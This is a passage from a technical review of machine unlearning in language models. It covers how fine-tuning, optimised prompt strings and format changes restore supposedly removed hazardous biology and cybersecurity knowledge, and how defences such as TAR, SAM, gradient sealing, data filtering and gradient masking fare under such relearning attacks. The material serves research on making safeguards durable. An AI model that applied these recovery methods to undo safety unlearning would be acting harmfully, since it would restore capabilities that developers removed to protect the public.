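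The wording and layout of the training data matter for the same reason. Feng and colleagues unlearned WMDP's biology material from one model by applying NPO to multiple-choice questions, and from another by applying RMU to full texts. They then trained both models further on retain-set material in each of the two formats. Recovery usually needed fewer examples when the format matched the one used in unlearning. A tester who picks the wrong format may find little recovery and mistakenly conclude that the knowledge is gone.

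Several experiments used written answers, so exaggerated scores can't explain all the evidence. Hu and colleagues recovered book titles, a character's name and passages from a novel, and Yoon, Hong and colleagues recovered exact names. But these experiments mostly used gradient ascent, NPO and related methods. The evidence on RMU and other methods that disturb representations relies more on multiple choice. Fan and colleagues also graded written answers after further training and found that forgetting weakened by that measure too.

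### What the field agrees on, and what remains open

In an August 2026 assessment, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed the published evidence and concluded that an attacker can consistently undo state-of-the-art unlearning or safety training within dozens of training steps (updates of the weights). Designers of methods hardened against such attacks often report resistance to thousands of examples or more. When other researchers have tried to break these methods, the longest resistance that Casper and colleagues know of is several hundred steps, and methods that last longer tend to greatly reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

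Their assessment is a review rather than a new experiment, and the studies it cites on this point date from 2023 to 2025, so it can't rule out that a newer method does better. It still carries weight because it separates designers' own results from tests by other people, and the two differ greatly. Designers usually try a limited set of attacks, whereas an opponent can look for whichever one works.

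It is well established that fine-tuning can bring back knowledge that the standard unlearning methods were meant to remove. After unlearning and further training, models have reproduced invented titles and names that the further training data did not contain. A control that had never been trained on the titles could not produce them, so much of the supposedly forgotten information was still in the unlearned models' weights. Researchers also broadly agree that fine-tuning on the forgotten subject is a harsher test of unlearning than fine-tuning on an unrelated task.

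How much of an unlearned capability comes back in ordinary use is less certain. Some experiments recovered unlearned material by fine-tuning on unrelated text or even filler, while JensUn++ withstood further training on its retain set. Topic, sentence form, the unlearning method and the amount of training all affect the result, and few studies vary more than one or two of these at a time. Developers can't yet predict from published scores whether a customer's harmless fine-tuning will restore a particular capability.

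It is also unclear how well results about facts apply to capabilities. A test can check whether a model knows the year Pac-Man came out without revealing the answer. But planning an experiment or finding a software flaw draws on many skills that the model also needs for harmless work, and some of these improve with almost any relevant practice. For such abilities, the only convincing control is a model that never trained on the material. Researchers have begun to build such models by filtering pretraining data.

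The experiments also used small models. The largest with a reported size has nine billion parameters, far fewer than the most capable open-weight models. Larger models often learn from fewer examples, so they could recover unlearned knowledge faster, but they would also learn it faster if they had never had it. Telling these two effects apart would require a control model of the same size that never had the knowledge, and larger controls are more expensive to train.

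## Why does the capability return, and can unlearning be made to resist it?

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for why fine-tuning restores unlearned knowledge so easily, and more than one can be true of the same model. Each has led to a defence aimed at the weakness it describes, and the defence also tests the explanation. For example, if knowledge returns because the weights hardly moved, moving them further should slow its return.

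### A signal to withhold the answer

A model retrained without the forget set would treat questions about forgotten people like questions about people it had never encountered. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment that used TOFU's invented authors to test whether an unlearned model does the same. It compared the model's hidden representations of questions about authors it had to forget, authors it had to keep, and authors it had never seen. After unlearning, the kept and unseen authors were still close together, but the forgotten ones formed a separate cluster. This separation tended to be clearer for methods that appeared to work better.

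Ren and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent and its variants train the model to treat forget-set material in a prompt as a signal to behave as if it didn't know the answer. This behavior satisfies the training objective, which raises the model's error on forget-set text without requiring the fact itself to be removed.

Other experiments in their review support the same conclusion. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that a model could answer a forgotten question wrongly when given the whole question but correctly when given only part of it. Yuan and colleagues recovered 54 per cent of the forgotten knowledge by adding optimised strings to the prompt. Hong and colleagues put parts of the original model back into the unlearned one and found that unlearning had mainly changed coefficients in the output layer and left the stored knowledge in place.

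The separate cluster is weaker evidence than the recovered answers. It shows that the model can tell forgotten authors from unseen ones, but a model could do that and still have lost the facts about them. Some recovery methods are also too powerful to show that a model kept the facts. Chen and colleagues found that optimising a model's numerical inputs directly can make it produce text it has never seen.

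If a single mechanism suppresses all the forgotten facts, fine-tuning on a few of them could switch it off for the rest. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, call such a mechanism an *inhibitor* and try to make the model develop several. They divide the forget set at random into parts, say A, B and C, and unlearn in stages:

1. Make the model forget A while it keeps B and C.
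2. Make it forget A and B while it keeps C.
3. Make it forget all three.

Every stage also protects the general retain set. The first stage should create an inhibitor for A alone, because the model still has to answer questions about B and C. Later training on B should disable the inhibitors that cover B and leave the one for A working. C has no inhibitor of its own, so training on B can bring C back.

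A small classifier behaved as this account predicts. After ordinary unlearning, retraining on B raised accuracy on A from 2 to 93 per cent. After layered unlearning, the same retraining raised accuracy on A to only 30 per cent, but retraining on A still restored accuracy on B to 96 per cent.

Qian and colleagues then split the WMDP questions into three parts and applied the method to Zephyr. They retrained the model on one part, using either multiple-choice questions or ordinary text, and tested it on the other two. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the most favourable combination and the average over all six.

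| Method | Retrain on C, test on A: questions | Retrain on C, test on A: text | Average: questions | Average: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 43 | 50 | 42.5 | 47.3 |
| Layered RMU | 26 | 36 | 38.5 | 46.5 |
| SimNPO | 52 | 55 | 50.8 | 50.5 |
| Layered SimNPO | 42 | 47 | 41.8 | 41.7 |

Layered RMU kept accuracy on A close to chance when the retraining used questions about C. But a developer can't choose which part of the material someone else will have, and on average layering gave RMU almost no protection against retraining on text. Layering improved SimNPO's resistance to retraining by about nine points in both formats, although its accuracy after retraining was still far above chance.

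The results fit the idea of separate inhibitors, which suppress knowledge without removing it. The method also needs more computation and careful tuning at each stage. Qian and colleagues accepted models that had lost up to 10 per cent of their accuracy on retained material. They note that the model has to distinguish between the parts in every pair, and the number of pairs grows from 3 with three parts to 45 with ten. They did not test fine-tuning on unrelated data.

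### Weights that stay close to the original

Unlearning usually changes a model's weights only slightly. Further training may then move them back towards their original values, even if the training data is harmless and contains nothing from the forget set.

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) tested this on image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch. In one experiment, the researchers trained a network to sort 50,000 small pictures into ten classes, then used unlearning methods to make it forget a tenth of the aeroplane pictures, chosen because they were unusual. A network retrained without those pictures got about half of them right, and so did the unlearned networks. Fine-tuning the unlearned networks on only the remaining pictures raised accuracy on the forgotten ones to nearly 100 per cent for many methods. The retrained network stayed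 at about 50 per cent after the same fine-tuning, so the unlearned networks could not have learned the answers from the remaining pictures.

This is unusually clean evidence that the forget set still influenced the model after unlearning. The effect appeared only for unusual pictures, because typical ones had left little in the model to forget or recover.

Two measurements predicted how well a network resisted relearning. One was the distance between its weights and the original ones:

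$$\lVert \theta_u - \theta_0 \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i (\theta_{u,i} - \theta_{0,i})^2}$$

If three weights change by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 and the others stay the same, the distance is 0.3. The other measurement was *linear mode connectivity*, which is whether the loss stays low all along the straight line between the original network's weights and the unlearned network's, or rises to form a barrier.

Siddiqui and colleagues therefore added terms to the unlearning objective that push the weights away from their starting point. The resulting networks resisted relearning much better than networks whose unlearning targeted their outputs or hidden representations. The researchers also tested cruder ways of moving the weights, such as halving all of them or setting a fifth of them to zero, and then repaired the network by training it on the retain set.

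*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its procedure repeatedly blends the current weights with random ones. After enough repetitions, the blended weights look like those of an untrained network, and no trace would remain of the forget set or anything else the network had learned.

That limit shows why the approach is hard to transfer to language models. The further a method moves the weights, the more damage it may have to repair. The image classifiers were trained for 300 passes through their data, and unlearning took another 100. Unlearning that took a comparable share of a language model's original training would be very expensive, and the method would need a retain set broad enough to rebuild everything the model should still know.

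Distance can't be the whole explanation either, because reordering the neurons within a layer, together with their connections, can move the weights a long way without changing what the network computes. The move has to destroy the knowledge, and in these experiments a large distance was a good sign that it had. Nobody knows yet whether distance is as good a sign in a large language model.

### A solution in a sharp valley

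If a tiny change in the weights is enough to undo the forgetting, fine-tuning will undo it quickly. Suppose a model has a single weight *w*, and its forget loss, which is low when the model has forgotten, has two valleys. The loss is $100w^2$ near 0 and $0.05 + 4(w-3)^2$ near 3. Ordinary unlearning would lead to the first valley because its bottom is slightly lower, but the forgetting lasts better in the second because it is wider. If fine-tuning shifts the weight by 0.1 from the bottom, the loss rises from 0 to 1 in the first valley and only from 0.05 to 0.09 in the second.

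*Sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM), originally a way of making models generalise better, looks for wide valleys. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, apply it to the forget loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \rho}\ L_{\text{forget}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The inner maximum stands for the most damaging small change δ that later training could make, where the developer sets the largest allowed size, ρ. With ρ at 0.1 in the example, the method compares losses of 1 and 0.09 and chooses the wide valley. Finding the worst δ exactly would take too long, so the program approximates it:

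1. Compute the gradient of the forget loss at the current weights.
2. Take a temporary step of length ρ in the direction that raises the forget loss fastest.
3. Compute the forget gradient again at that point.
4. Go back to the earlier weights and update them with this second gradient and the retain gradient.

For small steps, this is roughly the same as adding ρ times the length of the gradient to the forget loss, so the method penalises steep slopes. Fan and colleagues also tried four other ways of smoothing the loss: averaging it over random changes to the weights, averaging the weights saved during training, penalising the slope directly, and penalising how fast the slope changes.

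They added each one to negative preference optimisation (NPO), applied the combination to Zephyr, and tested the resulting models on WMDP's biology questions. They then retrained the models on 20, 40 or 60 texts from the forget set. All figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Method | MMLU after unlearning | Biology after unlearning | 20 texts | 40 texts | 60 texts | 20 texts, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
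| NPO | 44 | 26 | 43 | 61 | 63 | 63 |
| With SAM | 42 | 26 | 30 | 50 | 55 | 41 |
| With random smoothing | 41 | 26 | 35 | 50 | 59 | 58 |
| With weight averaging | 46 | 26 | 31 | 55 | 60 | 57 |
| With slope penalty | 45 | 27 | 39 | 56 | 57 | 57 |
| With curvature penalty | 43 | 25 | 38 | 56 | 57 | 48 |

SAM helped most, particularly against short retraining. It also resisted retraining better than plain NPO when the model was later trained on news articles, arithmetic problems or film reviews. But retraining on 60 texts still restored most of the lost accuracy. SAM itself lowered the model's MMLU score by only two points, but it was added to a version of NPO that had already lowered the score from about 58 to 44.

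The method protects only against small changes to the weights, within a limit set by ρ, and longer training can move the weights past that limit. When Fan and colleagues made ρ ten times as large, the larger value interfered with the unlearning itself.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found less benefit from SAM in a heavier test, which retrained models on four fifths of the forgotten facts and tested them on the rest. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model unlearned with NPO, accuracy on cybersecurity questions returned to 57.1 per cent without SAM and 57.7 with it, about the same as the original model's 57.6. In biology, SAM reduced the recovered accuracy from 66.7 to 61.9 per cent, compared with 64.0 for the original model. So the width of the valley seems to affect how fast knowledge returns after a little training, but it doesn't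 prevent recovery after a lot of training.

### Changes in the dominant components

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation based on where unlearning changes a model's hidden representations. *Principal component analysis* finds the direction in which these representations vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary next most, and so on. In the Llama model, the first few directions, called dominant components, accounted for most of the variation in the representations of forget-set text. Each of the remaining directions, called minor components, accounted for very little.

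The researchers measured how much of the change that unlearning made along each component disappeared again after retraining. If $h_0$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ are the representations before unlearning, after unlearning and after retraining, and $v_k$ is the direction of component *k*, then

$$\text{recovery}_k = \frac{(h_u - h_r)\cdot v_k}{(h_u - h_0)\cdot v_k}$$

Standard unlearning methods made most of their changes to representations along the dominant components, where retraining often reversed more than 90 per cent of the change. For example, if a representation measures 10 along a dominant component, falls to 2 in unlearning and returns to 9.5 in retraining, it has recovered 7.5 of the 8 it lost, or 94 per cent. If it measures 1 along a minor component, falls to 0.2 and returns only to 0.3, the recovery is about 13 per cent.

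The explanation is that many different texts share the dominant components, so training on some forgotten texts restores them for the others as well. By treating the network as approximately linear, Xiao and colleagues derive an estimate of the recovery after *T* training steps:

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2 T}$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along component *k* and *c* is a constant. If $c\,\sigma_k^2$ is 0.1 for a dominant component, 30 steps restore about 95 per cent of the change. A component with a hundredth of that variance recovers about 3 per cent in those 30 steps and would need 3,000 to reach 95 per cent.

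Their method, *minor component unlearning* (MCU), removes the average representation and the dominant components before it computes the forget loss. For the dominant components, the calculation is

$$P(h) = h - \sum_{k=1}^{K} (h \cdot v_k)\,v_k$$

If a representation is (5, 1) and the only dominant direction is (1, 0), the loss is computed from (0, 1) alone. Changing the first number no longer reduces the loss, so training has to change the second.

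They combined MCU with RMU and with *MLP breaking*, which makes the output of certain layers point in a different direction from before. They also used an earlier technique by Sondej and Yang, called CIR, which removes dominant components from the gradients. The biology results on Llama show what each part contributes:

| Method | MMLU (%) | Biology after unlearning (%) | Biology after retraining (%) |
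|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 64.0 | – |
| RMU | 45.5 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU with CIR | 63.7 | 27.9 | 47.6 |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 63.5 | 32.2 | 39.5 |
| MLP breaking | 58.7 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 64.8 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.5 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

The last row is impressive because the model still scored close to chance after retraining on most of the forgotten facts, and it had lost less than a point on MMLU. The same combination held cybersecurity accuracy to 31.6 per cent, compared with 37.2 without MCU. Adding MCU also reduced recovery in a Gemma and a Qwen model.

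Most of the improvement in biology came from CIR, which cut the recovered accuracy by 29 points. MCU cut it by another 3, but the test had at most 157 questions, a fifth of the full set, so that difference could easily be chance. Both techniques steer unlearning away from dominant components, so their combined success supports the explanation even if MCU's contribution is uncertain.

In a harsher test, Xiao and colleagues also trained the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's internal activations. Biology accuracy rose only from 23.9 to 28.0 per cent. This is a good check on a method that works by changing representations, though anyone with the original model would not need to do it.

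The method is sensitive to detail. When the researchers skipped the step that removes the average representation, biology accuracy after retraining was 35.4 per cent, worse than with CIR alone. The formula predicts only that minor components recover slowly, not that they never recover. The researchers argue that these components may never recover properly, because the retraining gradients along them tend to cancel out, but this argument also relies on the linear approximation. The researchers were testing their own method, and earlier defences also did well when their designers tested them.

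### Rehearsing the attack during training

Some defences simulate an attempt to recover the knowledge and train the model to withstand it. The best known is *tampering attack resistance* (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). The procedure begins with an unlearning step similar to RMU. A second stage then repeats these steps:

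1. Copy the unlearned model and fine-tune the copy on the forbidden subject, as an attacker might.
2. Measure how well the copy has recovered the subject.
3. Update the model itself so that the same fine-tuning would recover less.
4. Keep its representations of other text close to what they were.

In outline, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_a L_{\text{resist}}\big(a(\theta)\big) + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

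where $a(\theta)$ stands for the weights after simulated attack *a*. The resistance loss is low when the copy's predictions are still uncertain after fine-tuning. Tracing exactly how a change in the starting weights affects the end of a training run would take too much computing, so TAR uses a simpler approximation.

TAR's designers tested it against 28 versions of fine-tuning and claimed it resisted for up to 5,000 steps. Che and colleagues compared eight methods and also found TAR the hardest to reverse, but the model treated with it could barely hold a conversation. Siddiqui and colleagues added TAR to three unlearning methods in image classifiers, and it made none of them more resistant.

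*Latent adversarial training* simulates the attack inside the model. While the model processes a text, the training program looks for the small change to its hidden activations that would do most to bring the unwanted answer back, then adjusts the weights so that the answer stays suppressed despite the change:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon}\ L_{\text{forget}}(\theta;\, h + \delta) + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

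This resembles SAM, except that δ changes the activations *h* instead of the weights. It also takes much less compute than TAR because it doesn't simulate whole training runs. Researchers hope that a model that withstands disturbed activations will also withstand unusual prompts and changes to its weights. Che and colleagues' results give little reason to expect resistance to weight changes, since tampering restored more biology knowledge after RMU with latent adversarial training than after RMU alone. However, the extra training did not make the model worse at conversation.

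### When other researchers repeated the tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined TAR and the noise-based defence RepNoise. They tested the designers' released models and attacked them only with fine-tuning, which the designers said the models could resist.

They first repeated three of the TAR tests with the designers' own software, running each five times with different random choices. The designers had reported that two of these tests recovered nothing and the third raised biology accuracy to about 45 per cent. The new results varied widely and their range included the designers' figures, but the best run of every test exceeded 60 per cent, close to the original model's accuracy. Someone who wants the capability back needs only one run to succeed, so an average or a single run is a poor measure of the protection.

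RepNoise failed in a similar way. Its designers had reported that a model still refused more than 90 per cent of harmful requests after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but they had always presented the examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, the most successful fine-tuning runs at two of the three training settings produced a model about as harmful as one with no defence. Switching to widely used training software made fine-tuning restore harmful behaviour more reliably under both defences.

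TAR's apparent strength was partly accidental. It made some kinds of fine-tuning unstable, and its designers counted the resulting damage as resistance. In the tests it passed, the first few training steps produced extremely large gradients, which probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. When training began smoothly, the loss fell steadily and biology accuracy largely returned.

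Two further results suggest that unlearning never removed the knowledge. Training the TAR model only on its retain set, which should have contained nothing it was meant to forget, largely restored its biology accuracy. An early version of TAR scored about 25 per cent on the biology questions in their standard format. Without retraining it, Qi and colleagues raised the score above 45 per cent by putting the questions in the model's usual chat format and reading the answers from its written replies.

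TAR's designers responded by asking the team to test a newer version, which became the main subject of the study. The newer version no longer gave more correct answers in the chat format, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions, and fine-tuning still restored most of its accuracy. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* had claimed robustness only within its own evaluation. The new results don't strictly contradict that claim, but they show how little it covered. In the original paper's biology tests, 20 of the 28 attacks used the same dataset with different training settings. The paper had also reported, without much emphasis, that fine-tuning with low-rank adapters largely broke the defence.

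A defence that only makes the capability harder to recover can still be useful, provided its designers state the kinds of training they tested and report the worst result for each. Qi and colleagues compare a sensible claim about a defence to the rating of a safe, which may certify that an expert with common burglary tools can't open it within 15 minutes.

### Weakening the gradients of later training

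Fine-tuning changes a model through gradients, so a defence could try to make those gradients small. *Invariant risk minimisation*, originally developed to help models cope with unfamiliar data, trains a model to be optimal in several environments at once. Its usual penalty adds up the squared slopes of the loss in each environment, where the slope is how fast the loss changes as the model's output is scaled slightly up or down. If two environments have slopes of 0.3 and −0.3, the average slope is zero, but the penalty is 0.18 because training on either one alone would still change the model.

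For unlearning, the environments are tasks for which someone might later fine-tune the model. If none of these tasks strongly pushes the weights to change, training on one should undo less of the unlearning. Wang and colleagues introduced this approach in 2025 as *invariant LLM unlearning* (ILU). It is mainly a defence against ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, so retraining the model on the forbidden subject is a severe test of it.

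In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (September 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues also try to stop a model from learning material it has never seen. Their method, gradient sealing, targets the forbidden subject directly. They found that suppressing a subject in advance with NPO wasn't enough. They took a two-billion-parameter Qwen model that had never learned about 20 invented authors, applied NPO to some facts about them, and then trained the model on other facts about the same authors. Its score for reciting the new facts still rose from 0.112 to 0.326.

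The method relies on *gates*, which control how much of a signal passes through parts of each layer. In many current models, a gate with input *u* has the value

$$\phi(u) = \frac{u}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

During training, the gradient that reaches the weights behind a gate is multiplied by the slope of this function. The slope is 0.5 when *u* is 0, but only about −0.0004 when *u* is −10. A gate with a strongly negative input therefore lets through almost no gradient, and its weights barely change. Gradient sealing has three steps:

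1. Fine-tune a disposable copy of the model on a sample of the forbidden subject, and record which gates have higher inputs afterwards.
2. Choose the gates whose inputs rose most.
3. Go back to the original model and train it to push the inputs of those gates below a negative threshold on forbidden text, while it suppresses forbidden answers and keeps its other abilities.

With the threshold written as τ, the sealing part of the loss averages

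$$\max(0,\ u - \tau)^2$$

over the chosen gates. An input of −4 with a threshold of −6 adds 4 to the loss, and any input below −6 adds nothing.

In a preliminary experiment, researchers blocked all training through the most sensitive tenth of the gates in each layer. The model learned 24 per cent less of the forbidden material, so most of the learning still happened through other parts of the network.

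In the main test on dangerous knowledge, Li and colleagues adjusted each Zephyr model to keep at least 95 per cent of its general ability. They then retrained it on documents on the forbidden subject that the defence had not used. The table gives accuracy after 125 updates.

| Defence | Biology (%) | Cybersecurity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 43.8 |
| RMU | 34.8 | 32.5 |
| NPO | 36.4 | 31.1 |
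| NPO with SAM | 38.5 | 35.6 |
| RepNoise | 35.7 | 35.0 |
| ILU | 40.0 | 33.1 |
| Gradient sealing | 34.1 | 30.2 |

Gradient sealing did best in both subjects, but only by about a point. Plain RMU did almost as well, even though other researchers have reversed it with a small amount of fine-tuning, so this test is too mild to show that a stronger defence would last. NPO did better without SAM than with it, the reverse of what SAM's designers found.

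The results on invented authors varied with the model. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, Li and colleagues recorded the highest score it reached for reciting forbidden facts while keeping at least 90 per cent of its general ability. Sealing lowered this score from 50 to 28 per cent, and ILU lowered it to 31. On the eight-billion-parameter Llama, the score was 54 per cent without any defence and 86 with sealing. On a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model, five passes of training on facts that the defence hadn't used gave a score of 93 per cent with sealing and 91 without. The score was 45 per cent when the developer had sealed the model against the same facts used later, so protection on that model depended on knowing in advance which facts someone would try to teach it.

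The sealed models could still learn harmless material. After two passes of ordinary fine-tuning, three of them had losses within 0.005 of those of the undefended models. But training on forbidden facts removed part of the sealing. On the two-billion-parameter Qwen model, sealing's lead over NPO with SAM had shrunk to less than 0.2 percentage points after ten passes.

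## Do filtering, localisation and distillation remove capabilities more durably?

Defences added to a finished model have to suppress or remove knowledge that is already in its weights. Data filtering, localisation and distillation are meant to avoid that problem. Filtering keeps the unwanted subject out of the training data, localisation confines it to parameters that the developer later deletes, and distillation trains a model on another model's outputs without copying that model's weights. Someone who wants the capability back then has to train the model on the subject, which should take more data than restoring knowledge that is still in the weights.

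### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Some learned from ordinary text, and others from text without the hazardous biology that the WMDP benchmark covers. The filter has two stages:

1. A list of keywords picks out documents that contain at least two of the terms. Another language model drew up the list from WMDP's biology forget set. About 92 per cent of pretraining documents pass this stage and need no further check.
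2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, scores the rest. The program removes those that score above a threshold.

Running both stages took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and deleted every pretraining document the keywords flagged, or 8.4 per cent of the total. The researchers trained every model on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models' reduced knowledge was not due to training on less text.

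O'Brien and colleagues also found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the usual test, WMDP's biology questions, far above chance. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model never sees the options together, and the software compares the probability the model assigns to each one. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this version, and their general knowledge did not suffer.

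The researchers then fine-tuned the models on WMDP's biology forget set for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this far better than models protected by representation rerouting, with or without latent adversarial training. For comparison, the longest resistance that Casper and colleagues found in independent tests of defences was several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid representation rerouting but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, as one would expect if those models had no hidden biology knowledge for harmless training to uncover.

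Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that a person supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers and included the relevant abstract in each prompt. The filtered models answered well, but models with representation rerouting did not, so the two defences complement each other. No model withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract. The researchers point out that anyone who can find the right paper could also read it without the model's help. They also see an advantage for a company that runs a filtered model on its own servers, because it could connect the model to a library of sensitive papers for trusted users only.

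The researchers also tried training the models on false biology, on the theory that this would make correct biology harder to learn later than leaving the topic out would. They had a language model rewrite the forget set with errors and mixed the result into the last phase of training. This slowed relearning slightly at best, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology helped the models exploit patterns in the test.

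### Filtering individual tokens

Deleting a document also deletes everything harmless in it, while a document that passes the filter may still contain a few lines on the unwanted subject. A model can learn from those lines, as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from short phrases in English documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore filters tokens instead of documents.

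Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. To label the training text, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's hidden representations into recognisable features. A token counts as medical if it strongly activates at least two medical features, or if it activates one and is next to a token already labelled medical. The second rule lets the label cover all of "insert the catheter" rather than only "catheter". They labelled a sample this way and used it to train a classifier that needs much less compute, which then labelled the whole corpus.

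They tested two ways of using the labels. *Loss masking* leaves the medical tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. *Removal* also replaces those tokens with a placeholder. Masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may still learn something about medical words from having them in its input. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

Among models with 521 million parameters, those trained on token-filtered text did better on biology than those trained on document-filtered text, for the same loss of performance on medicine. The difference grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. The model trained with document filtering did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. The filtered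 models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one model described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

Document filtering had only a modest advantage over unlearning when Rathi and Radford fine-tuned models on medical research articles, although it had looked far stronger than rival defences in *Deep Ignorance*. They counted the tokens each 1.8-billion-parameter model needed to predict such articles as well as the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens as a model unlearned with RMU, which scrambles hidden representations. The model trained with loss masking needed three times as many as the RMU model, and the one trained with token removal needed 13 times as many.

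Token removal made it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions, although a lack of knowledge about a subject might be expected to make this harder. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without starting to refuse ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering could hardly distinguish medical questions from ordinary requests and refused both at similar rates. Rathi and Radford think refusal training only requires a model to separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't. Their token-filtered models were poor at distinguishing one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily give such a model different rules for neurology and infectious disease.

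When the researchers flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in the labelling error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold, which deletes more medical text but also more harmless text. Larger models can learn the harmless subjects from what remains, though they still lose some general ability under stricter filtering.

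### Localisation and mislabelled text

Those errors are the main argument for localisation. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* is set to catch 98 per cent of hazardous documents, only 44 per cent of the documents it flags are hazardous. A developer has to choose between deleting a lot of useful text and letting some dangerous text through.

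Cloud and colleagues proposed *gradient routing* in 2024 as a way to soften that choice. It controls which parameters each text can change. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called *selective gradient masking*, which reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. In a model with 254 million parameters, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads in each layer, which are the components that pass information between tokens, and 64 of its 4,096 hidden units. Training then works as follows:

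1. For text labelled as unwanted, the program computes the gradients for the whole model but updates only the reserved parameters.
2. For text labelled as wanted, it switches the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
3. For text without a confident label, it trains all the parameters normally.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

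The original version of gradient routing blocks gradients at the model's activations, which also distorts the updates to other parameters. Selective gradient masking blocks only the updates to the weights that should not change. In the researchers' tests, selective gradient masking removed more of the unwanted material than the original version and did less damage to the rest.

Mislabelled text could do harm in the third step because it can change every parameter. In practice, it mostly changes the reserved ones. Once training on labelled examples has stored a subject in those parameters, further text on that subject changes them most, whether or not it is labelled. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring gradients, which showed that unlabelled text on the unwanted subject changed the reserved parameters, relative to their size, much more than the others.

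They measured the remaining leakage with children's stories in English and Spanish, using models that were supposed to lose Spanish. In one run, the labels missed a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens. After deletion of the reserved parameters, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English stories and 965,000 Spanish tokens. That is a leakage of

$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

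With filtering, the leakage is 1 by definition, because the model trains normally on everything the filter misses. In the largest model in this experiment, which had 64 million parameters, leakage stayed below 0.02 even when the labels missed 40 per cent of the Spanish. Leakage was higher in smaller models, so it may be even lower in larger ones, but 64 million parameters is tiny by current standards.

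In the more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from the 254-million-parameter model, trained on English Wikipedia with Wikipedia's own topic labels. They compared it with two filtered models. They had trained one without biology articles, and the other without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture that was half biology, until it predicted biology articles as well as an unfiltered model did.

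| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 |

Removal by localisation lasted about as long as removal by strict filtering, and the model kept more knowledge of related subjects. Localisation reduced computing efficiency by about 5 or 6 per cent. It also left the model slightly worse at general text, which may explain part of its resistance to relearning. In the later stages, it relearned biology at the same rate as a less-trained filtered model that was equally good at general text.

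A single training run also gives the developer two models, one with the reserved parameters for trusted users and one without them for everyone else, which is useful regardless of how durable the removal is.

### Distilling an unlearned model

All of these methods require a new pretraining run, whereas distillation starts from an existing model. The case for it rests on an experiment that shows a limit of unlearning. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were practically the same. Judged by outputs alone, this was perfect unlearning. Yet when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

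A third model started from random weights and imitated the same English-only teacher. It learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher. The two imitators had the same target and ended with nearly the same outputs, so the difference must come from their starting weights. The same pattern appeared in arithmetic, where the models had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

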